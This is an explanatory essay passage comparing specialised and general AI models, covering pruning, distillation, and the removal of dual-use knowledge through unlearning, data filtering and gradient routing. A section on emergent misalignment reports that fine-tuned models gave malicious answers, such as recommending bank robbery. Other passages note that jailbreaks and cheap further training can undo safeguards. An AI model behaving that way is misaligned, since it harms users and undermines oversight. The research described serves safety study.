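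The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. It made up test inputs, ran the programs on them, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then used a scoring formula that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests to choose up to 50 programs to submit. With this procedure o1-ioi scored 213 points, while 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average.

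OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, without the special strategy. For each problem, o3 generated about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | Points at IOI 2024 (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | – |
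| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (early versions) | 2724 | 395.64 |

The o3 model learned some of the engineers' techniques during training. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' answers.

This result is easy to overstate. The hand-tuned system clearly beat o1, the general model it came from. It lost to o3, a newer model trained with far more reinforcement learning, which OpenAI tested only after the contest. Tuning o3 for programming might have improved it as well. Still, the comparison suggests that a specialist's lead may last only until the next general model arrives, unless its developer keeps repeating the tuning.

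Hand-designed strategies are still useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching the gold-medal level at the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Like OpenAI's engineers, the team generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

### Finance

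BloombergGPT is the best-known example of a specialised model being outperformed by a general one. The financial data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter language model from scratch in 2023, on roughly equal parts financial documents and general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%.

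GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on tasks that required reasoning, but BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements. That work is always the same, and an older, much smaller and simpler statistical model trained specifically for it beat them both. Good data in one field couldn't make up for GPT-4's much bigger training effort, but the comparison doesn't show that Bloomberg's financial data was useless.

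### The bitter lesson

People often explain results like these with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a field into their systems, which helps at first. Then computers get faster, and simpler methods that use the extra computation to search through more possibilities or learn from more data overtake the hand-built ones. In chess, for example, programs that searched very deeply outperformed programs in which researchers had tried to encode how good players think.

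The defeat of o1-ioi fits this pattern, since a strategy designed by people lost to one learned by a model. But the bitter lesson is about where a system's ability comes from, and it doesn't settle how many tasks the system should cover. AlphaZero followed Sutton's recommendation, starting with the rules of chess and no human strategy and becoming superhuman through an enormous amount of computation. The network it produced for chess still played only chess.

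In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson and still argue for specialisation. They expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structure, but that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. This seems right, but whether concentrating on one field beats learning many at once is a separate question that depends on how much the fields have in common.

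### Proteins and chess

AlphaFold is the strongest example in favour of specialised systems. To predict a protein's shape, it compares the protein's sequence (the order of the small molecules in its chain) with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold's designers built the network to work with such pairs of positions and trained it on structures determined in the laboratory. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

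A language model has no comparable advantage, because it learns mostly from text, and written descriptions of proteins contain little of the detailed information that AlphaFold uses. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist, unless it contains something like one.

Chess favours specialists for a different reason. A language model has plenty of chess games and books to learn from, but an engine such as Stockfish can examine millions of positions every second, and a language model that chooses its moves by writing out its reasoning can search far fewer. Goldfeder and colleagues note that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player.

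Still, a general-purpose model doesn't have to beat these systems to use them. If it can run software, it can call Stockfish for a chess move or AlphaFold for a protein structure, then explain the result to the user. The specialised system is still the best at its task, but the user deals with a general one. AlphaFold's success therefore supports the near-term claim less than it first appears to.

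### Why breadth can help or hurt

Learning one task sometimes improves performance on another, which researchers call positive transfer. A network that has learned French learns Spanish more easily, because the two languages share a lot of grammar and vocabulary. Mathematics and programming both benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning, so practice at one may well help with the other.

There is also a statistical argument for learning from everything together. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, present it as one of the better arguments against their own position. It rests on a result called Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures three or more unrelated quantities, once each, and every measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement.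 Stein's result implies that it is better to multiply every measurement by

1 − (p − 2) / S

where p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements. If the measurements are 2, 4 and 4, then S is 36 and the multiplier is 35/36, so each estimate shrinks by about 3%. Whatever the true values are, this method has a lower total squared error on average. That is very surprising, because the estimate of each quantity now depends on measurements that have nothing to do with it.

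However, the guarantee covers only the total. The estimate of any single quantity may get worse, so someone who cares about just one can't be sure of benefiting. Similarly, a hospital that only wants to read X-rays can't be sure of benefiting from a more general system. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the argument doesn't account for the extra computation and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. In practice, combining data from many sources can expose private information and give attackers more opportunities to slip in harmful examples.

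The opposite effect, negative transfer, occurs when learning one task makes a network worse at another. Training adjusts the same parameters for every task. If raising a parameter would improve translation but lowering it would improve chess, the two adjustments partly cancel out. A network of a given size can also store only so much, so learning one task can leave less room for others. A bigger network eases both problems, but it costs more to train and run.

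Some developers reduce the conflict by dividing the network into parts and using only a few of them for each piece of text. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, has 550 billion parameters but uses about 55 billion at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues see such designs as an admission that specialisation works best. They may be right about the engineering, but the design doesn't make the whole system narrow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks. By that standard, a model with many specialised parts can be as general as any other.

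### The cost argument for small specialists

A specialised system can also be the better choice if it is good enough and much cheaper. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue this about AI agents in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with other software. Most agents send every step to a large general-purpose model, but many steps are simple and repetitive, such as copying the date and total from an invoice into a fixed format, and hardly need a model with such broad abilities.

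Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one user. In 2025 this meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can also tune a small model in a few hours on specialised chips. The model can be trained to use a single output format, so that it rarely gives an answer that other software can't read.

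They also describe how a company could switch from a large model to small ones. The company records the requests its agent sends to the large model, removes any private information, and sorts the requests into recurring tasks. It then tunes a small model for each task on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. It can use distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large one's answers. Most of the small model's skill may then come from the general model it replaces.

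Critics reply that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues answer that tuning can make the small model as reliable as the task requires, and that agents can break difficult work into steps simple enough for it. This doesn't show that the small model would be better, since a company could tune the large model too, but the company may have no use for the extra ability when processing invoices.

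A harder objection to answer is that a provider serving thousands of customers with one large model can keep its machines busy all day, while a company running its own specialised model pays for idle machines and for staff to maintain them. Suppose a request costs 1 cent with the large model and a tenth of that with the small one. A company with a million requests a month would save $9,000, which might cover the upkeep, but one with 10,000 requests would save only $90, which wouldn't. Belcak and colleagues concede that this issue is unresolved and that the answer varies from case to case.

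They also expect many agents to combine small models for routine steps with a large one for conversation or difficult reasoning. Specialised models might then handle most requests, but the agents would still depend on general-purpose models.

### Which tasks still favour specialists

Specialised systems built from scratch are least likely to be overtaken where the important information isn't in text, as with proteins, or where fast search matters more than knowledge, as in chess. A clear way to score each answer also helps, because the designers can then train the system on exactly what they want. Small tuned models do well on simple, repetitive tasks. General-purpose models have the advantage when the work arrives in ordinary language, varies from one case to the next, or needs knowledge from several fields. Most office work and a good deal of science are like this.

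Between these extremes, the best system for a field is often a general model with some extra training. Such a model can be strong evidence that specialised training is useful without being narrow itself. The versions of Nemotron tuned for proofs started with everything the general model had learned, and the tuning was meant to add a skill, not to remove others. Even AlphaProof contains a language model, and half of BloombergGPT's training text was not about finance. A bank that uses a tuned model only to read invoices has a narrow product, but the model inside it may still be able to write code or give medical advice.

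## Can a system be trained to be strong in one field only?

A bank that wants a model that only reads invoices could train a new one on invoices alone, or take a general-purpose model and remove its other abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using networks that ranged from tiny ones to a language model with about a billion parameters. They point out that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. A model without this unrelated knowledge might be cheaper, and it might also be safer because it could have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand.

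### Learning a hard task from easier ones

The parity of a set of bits (0s and 1s) is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and 0 if it is even. The parity of 1,0 is 1, and the parity of 1,1 is 0. The four bits 1,0,1,1 contain three 1s, so their parity is 1. Taking the parity of the two smaller answers, 1 and 0, gives the same result. Anyone who can already find the parity of two bits can therefore find the parity of four with little extra work.

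Michaud and colleagues based their main experiment on this shortcut. Each input is a few control bits followed by a longer row of task bits. Every control bit has its own small set of task bits, and the sets don't overlap. When one or more control bits are on, the right answer is the parity of all the task bits in their sets. The network is trained only on inputs and right answers, so it has to learn which task bits count.

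In the small example below, the first control bit goes with the first and fourth task bits, and the second control bit goes with the second and sixth.

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The real experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit used four of the task bits, which gave four simple tasks on 4 bits each and a composite task on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five tasks, and 40 on the composite task alone. With the simple tasks included, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

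Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict the answer. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits can still do no better than chance, because the last bit decides the answer. Training makes small changes to a network's parameters, and with a large parity almost no small change helps. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak (2022) reports that small networks learned the parity of k bits hidden among n in roughly n^O(k) steps, a number that rises steeply as k grows. The number of possible sets of bits rises steeply too, from 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64 to about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

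In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer (a single row of units between input and output). With a standard random starting point and a common noisy version of the usual training method, the number of steps needed to make any real progress grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits. The obstacle is the training method, because such a network can represent the answer, needing only 17 hidden units for 16 bits. Gaussian elimination, a textbook algebraic procedure, can also find the relevant bits from a modest number of examples.

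The simple tasks probably help because the network's first hidden layer can learn the four small parities and its second can combine their answers, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. When Michaud and colleagues widened the single layer until the network had about as many parameters as the two-layer version, 16 of 40 succeeded, so the advantage came from depth, not size. This shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because even the networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the answers, did much better with the simple tasks than without them.

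The extra tasks were all components of the hard one, and the networks did not have to be taught any unrelated skill. The result therefore supports training a specialist on its field's prerequisites, as a medical student learns chemistry but not chess. It does not show that a specialist has to learn everything. Training that leads from simple tasks to harder ones is called a curriculum. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) cites experiments in image recognition, language processing and reinforcement learning in which a curriculum made training faster or the final model better.

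How much this matters for narrow AI depends on how broad a real field's prerequisites are. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They add that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. Law is less favourable, because a model that handles contract disputes needs ordinary English, some arithmetic, and a good idea of how businesses and people behave, and training it in all of these begins to resemble a general education.

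### A language model that knows only beams

Training on one field alone can work if the field is small and good data is easy to produce. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a 37.5-million-parameter language model for analysing the shafts that transmit power in machines. It works with Timoshenko beam theory, a set of equations for how a beam bends and shears under load.

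An ordinary computer program that solves these equations produced the model's training data. It generated 60,000 worked problems, each with a description in Portuguese, Python code for the solution, the numerical results and a series of checks. The problems had three levels of difficulty, from how far a shaft bends to whether repeated loading will break it. Even this very narrow model had a curriculum, though it stayed within the model's field. Training started with 70% of the problems drawn from the easiest level and gradually moved to equal shares of all three.

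Mini-Enedina's answers to 6,000 problems held back for testing passed every automated check of structure and numerical grounding. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, was about 1.08, where 1 would mean complete certainty. Leitão Filho and colleagues concede that much of the output is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict. On the hardest level, the model failed to stop in the right place 15% of the time.

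Mini-Enedina is useless outside its field. When asked about history, literature or even general physics, it produces repetitive, incoherent text. Leitão Filho and colleagues see an advantage in this, because nobody could mistake the output for an answer, while a general-purpose model may give a wrong answer that sounds confident and plausible. They would prefer a model that could detect questions outside its field and decline to answer them, which Mini-Enedina can't do.

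Mini-Enedina is good evidence that a language model can be truly narrow. Its strength is less certain, because the test problems came from the same program as the training problems and no engineer assessed the answers. Leitão Filho and colleagues also didn't compare it with a general model tuned on the same 60,000 problems, which they call a priority for future work. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether leaving out general text made the model better or only smaller. The model also learned from problems that a conventional program had already solved. Most fields, including law and medicine, have no such program to produce tens of thousands of correct answers.

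### Cutting down a general model

Pruning avoids the shortage of data by starting with a model that already has the desired ability. An engineer removes parts of the trained network and usually trains the rest a little further to recover lost performance. Deciding which parts to remove is difficult.

Michaud and colleagues give each part an ablation score, which measures how much the network's performance in the chosen field changes without that part:

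s(g) = | E[ L(θ) − L(θ without g) ] |

Here g is a group of parameters, such as all those attached to one neuron (a single unit of the network), and θ is the full set of parameters. L is the loss, a number that is higher when the network's answers are worse. E is the average over many examples from the chosen field. Suppose the average loss is 0.20. If switching off one neuron raises it to 0.21, that neuron's score is 0.01. If switching off a different neuron raises it to 0.90, that neuron's score is 0.70. The engineer removes the parts with the lowest scores first.

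In a large network, testing every part separately takes too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimate the score from the slope of the loss, which is how quickly the loss changes as each parameter changes. They multiply each slope by the parameter's distance from zero and add up the results for the group. This assumes that the slope stays the same as the parameters move to zero.

An engineer can also prepare a network for pruning with a "group lasso" penalty, which encourages it to do its work with fewer parts. The network trains further on the chosen field, but now it has to minimise

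E[ L(θ) ] + λR(θ), where R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ_{i in g} θ_i² )

The penalty R squares the parameters in each group, adds the squares, takes the square root, and then adds the results for all groups. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with the loss. For example, a neuron with parameters 3 and 4 contributes √(9 + 16) = 5. If the same sum of squares, 25, were split evenly between two neurons, each would contribute √12.5, or about 3.5, and the penalty would be about 7.1. The penalty is therefore lower when the work is concentrated in one neuron and the other shrinks to zero. The engineer can then remove the other neuron with little harm.

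Michaud and colleagues tried both methods on parity networks that had learned two unrelated families of tasks. They wanted to keep one family's composite task and remove the other's. With plain pruning, performance on the wanted task fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it even after they had removed many neurons. That is too little training to learn the task from nothing, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. Some of the unwanted task often survived too. Certain neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both families. This overlap varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values, and in some of them pruning removed the unwanted task completely.

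Training with the group lasso penalty worked better. After 10,000 steps, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without harming the wanted task, and could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. At least in a small network, then, extra training can separate skills that were mixed together, but removing chosen abilities from a large language model is harder.

### Digits and Python

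Distillation is the main alternative to pruning. The small "student" network copies even the probabilities that the large "teacher" gives to wrong answers. A teacher shown a badly written 6 might give 85% to "6" and 12% to "0". The student then learns that the digit is a 6 and also that it looks rather like a 0, which the correct label alone wouldn't tell it. Training reduces a measure of the gap between the two networks' outputs:

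Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The gap is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Michaud and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy, using as few neurons and as little training data as possible. Pruning beat both distillation and training from scratch. Only heavy pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. It was often best to prune the network to its final size in one step, despite the damage, and then retrain it. The group lasso also did well, but only with carefully chosen settings.

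They then turned to a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the narrow task of predicting the next piece of text in Python code. They compared pruned versions of this model with new models of various sizes, some trained on Python code directly and others distilled from a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models did much better.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards pruning, because a pruned model keeps the benefit of the original model's training, while the distilled students started from random parameters. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which general training before distillation improved student models substantially. They claim only that pruning looks more efficient for someone who already has a general model. This condition is realistic, since anyone can download Llama, but someone must still build a general model before it can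 be pruned into a narrow one.

### Where a network keeps its skills

Michaud and colleagues compared targeted pruning of the Llama model with removing parts at random. Targeted pruning did better at first, but surprisingly, the difference disappeared after enough retraining on Python. In one case they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After about 5,400 steps of retraining, the model with targeted cuts matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and the one with random cuts reached 1.301.

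If a language model had a set of "Python neurons", removing parts at random should do lasting damage, because it would destroy some of those neurons while sparing others unrelated to Python. Yet the randomly cut models recovered after retraining. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, since models trained from scratch on the same Python data did much worse, so some useful structure must have survived the cuts. The simplest explanation is that the skill is spread across much of the network, so that almost any large portion contains some of it.

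Researchers already had reason to expect this. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. According to one hypothesis, called superposition, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own pattern of activity across the two. Removing either neuron then damages every feature that depends on it, whichever field the feature belongs to.

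A weakness of the random-pruning result is that the targeted cuts relied on the quick estimate of each part's importance. When Michaud and colleagues compared this estimate with the ablation score on a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels between layers, so the targeted choice of channels was not much better than a random one. They acknowledge that their pruning strategy is simple, and a better method might still find parts that matter mainly for Python.

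They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so nobody knows whether these models became narrow or just smaller. Results from another pruning method give some reason for doubt. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) reports Llama3-8B's scores on general tests and on tests of the ability the model was meant to keep.

| | General tests (average) | Target tests (average) |
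|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.1 | 38.4 |
| Customised pruning | 47.5 | 29.8 |
| An older method, LLM-Pruner | 17.7 | 11.8 |

The customised method was far better than the older one, but the model still lost 26% of its general score and 22% of its target score. A company that wants a cheaper model might be happy with that, but it is a poor result for anyone who wants a narrow one, because the target ability fell almost as much as the general ability.

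### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning leaves a model's other abilities in place, and its effects can spread beyond the field of the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect, now known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared. It therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering.

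Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in other fields. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly malicious, while good advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers traced much of the change to a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Further training on only about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

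Later experiments suggest that the narrow lesson and its broad effect are hard to separate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the size of the training steps over time while teaching a model to give risky financial advice. They found no schedule under which the model learned this equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. Nadaf blocked a persona-like pattern throughout training. This cut the rate of malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The experiment used only one model, with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf also failed to reproduce, on that model, the difference in answers between training on insecure code and training on the security-course version.

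Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small language model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much they contributed to the misaligned pattern. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced the rate of malicious answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. This last test used only nine questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that training in different fields can change the same parts of a model.

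These experiments show that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour outside the field it was tuned on, but they don't show that its abilities spread. Training on bad car advice didn't make GPT-4o more skilled at crime. The change in behaviour is still a problem for anyone who hopes to make a narrow system by fine-tuning. An insurer that tunes a model on its own claims decisions would need to test it on subjects other than insurance.

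### Many skills or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes language models general. A model might contain a huge number of separate mechanisms, each suited to a particular task, and seem general because it has so many. Engineers should then in principle be able to copy the mechanisms for one field into a smaller model without losing strength in that field. Alternatively, the model's abilities might come mostly from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. A specialist as strong as the general model would then need the whole algorithm, and it might be very hard to build one that was still narrow.

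The experiments don't settle this. The parity networks clearly learned separate skills, which the group lasso could isolate, but Michaud and colleagues had designed the training tasks to be separate. The random-pruning result fits either view, because many distinct skills could each be spread across the whole network. The shared attention heads suggest some common machinery for a model's general manner of answering, but they aren't evidence of common machinery for reasoning.

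A mixture of the two seems more likely than either extreme. A language model could store its facts about tax law and chemistry separately while using the same methods to follow an argument, notice a contradiction or plan a series of steps. An engineer might then be able to build a tax specialist that knew no chemistry. But if it kept those methods, a user could paste a chapter of a chemistry textbook into its prompt and get sensible answers about it.

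## Can chosen abilities be kept out of a general model?

A developer who can't build a strong specialist might settle for a general-purpose model with a few abilities missing, which would be narrow only in a weak sense. It could still translate contracts and fix programs, but it would have no useful knowledge of, say, biological weapons. Most research on this concerns "dual-use" knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, much of what a vaccine maker knows about viruses would also help someone who wanted to spread one.

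Developers can filter the unwanted subject out of the training data, train a finished model to lose the ability, or confine the knowledge during training to a part of the network that they later delete.

### Refusing and being unable

Chatbot developers commonly train their models to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the model's parameters. A cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") can sometimes bring it out, and anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. Training a model to refuse to discuss chemistry therefore doesn't make it narrower, because its range of abilities stays the same.

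A model that gives bad answers about a subject may still hold the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model that lacks the internal mechanisms for a task from one that performs poorly at it. To tell the two apart, researchers give the model a limited amount of further training on the subject. If the ability returns almost at once, it was probably there all along, but if the model learns about as slowly as one never trained on the subject, the ability was probably absent.

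### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge from a model. A well-known method, RMU, uses two collections of text. For text from the unwanted field, training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, so the later layers receive something close to noise. For other text, training keeps the internal activity near what it was before. The method takes little computing because the developer can start with a finished model.

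Unlearned models often do badly on tests of the unwanted subject, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that further training consistently undoes the existing techniques within several hundred updates of the model's parameters. They also found that circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of unwanted text, quickly stopped working even when the further training had nothing to do with biology. A company that trained such a model further for its own business could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

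This is probably because unlearning leaves most of the original knowledge in place and teaches the model to bypass it. Removing the knowledge would require finding it, which is very hard if a network spreads each skill across many of its parts, as the pruning experiments on Python suggest.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering avoids this problem, because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They tried to keep the models from learning about subjects such as dual-use virology, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

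Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of key terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, where a small language model separates documents about an unwanted subject from those that only mention a pathogen in passing. More than 90% of documents did not need the second stage, and running the small model took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

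The strict version of the experiment used only the word list to filter documents, which removed 8.4% of them from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The milder version added the second check in the final phase and removed only 5.0% there.

It was hard to measure what the models didn't know. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the options side by side.

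On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss in general knowledge outside biology, common sense or reading comprehension. Circuit breaking initially worked about as well, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers trained the models further on text about the missing subjects, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after their original training did.

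In absolute terms, this is still not much protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap but think getting the text could be a serious obstacle. Even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

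O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the safeguard by teaching the models false biology. This often raised their scores on the test, perhaps because they learned enough biological language to guess well. The main result is also limited because the models were weaker than other open models of their size and the tests covered only one area of knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

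Filtering out whole documents is crude, because a model can learn from short passages that the filter misses. The early language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from scraps of French inside English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which is a hard test because the two subjects overlap so much.

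The method has two versions. In one, the model can see a medical word as context but doesn't learn to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the word. With the second version, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These fractions measure how little medicine the model learned during training, but relearning it would not take 7,000 times as long.

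On questions from two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford also found that a model that knows little about a subject can be easier to train to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers declined medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the others, probably because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. But the filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily permit one and forbid the other.

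Filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added more errors, the filter quickly became less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding even slightly suspicious text, but this also removes useful text and makes the model worse in general.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

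Gradient routing can work better when labels are missing. In training, each example produces a gradient, which is a set of small changes to the network's parameters. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on what the example is about, so that the network learns different subjects in different parts of itself.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then rebuild the image from them. Of these numbers, training on the digits 0 to 4 could change only how the network computed the first 16, and training on 5 to 9 could change only how it computed the last 16. After training, a separate network given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild the digits from 5 to 9 but not the others.

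To apply gradient routing to language models, researchers add extra neurons to some layers, train the model so that it learns the unwanted subject mainly in those neurons, and then delete them. A little further training on the wanted material repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested this with children's stories, treating any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as unwanted. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the subject better than every method they compared it with, including filtering.

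It can do this because of an effect they call absorption. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one part of a model. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, although nobody had routed them. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, even unlabelled examples of that subject seem to change mainly that part. Filtering has no such effect, so a model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

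Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), some of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved part. For some of the text labelled as safe, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text can change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

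They measured absorption with a small model that read stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted ability. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read about 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. To test how thorough the removal was, they counted how many more training steps the model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

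| Method | Steps to regain biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Selective masking | 350 |

Selective masking resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did but kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science. However, it made the model learn more slowly in general, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the computation.

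Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, later gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. A hospital's researchers could use a version with virology, while the public uses one without it. When half the training data had no labels, the model with its modules off was about as good in those four fields as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

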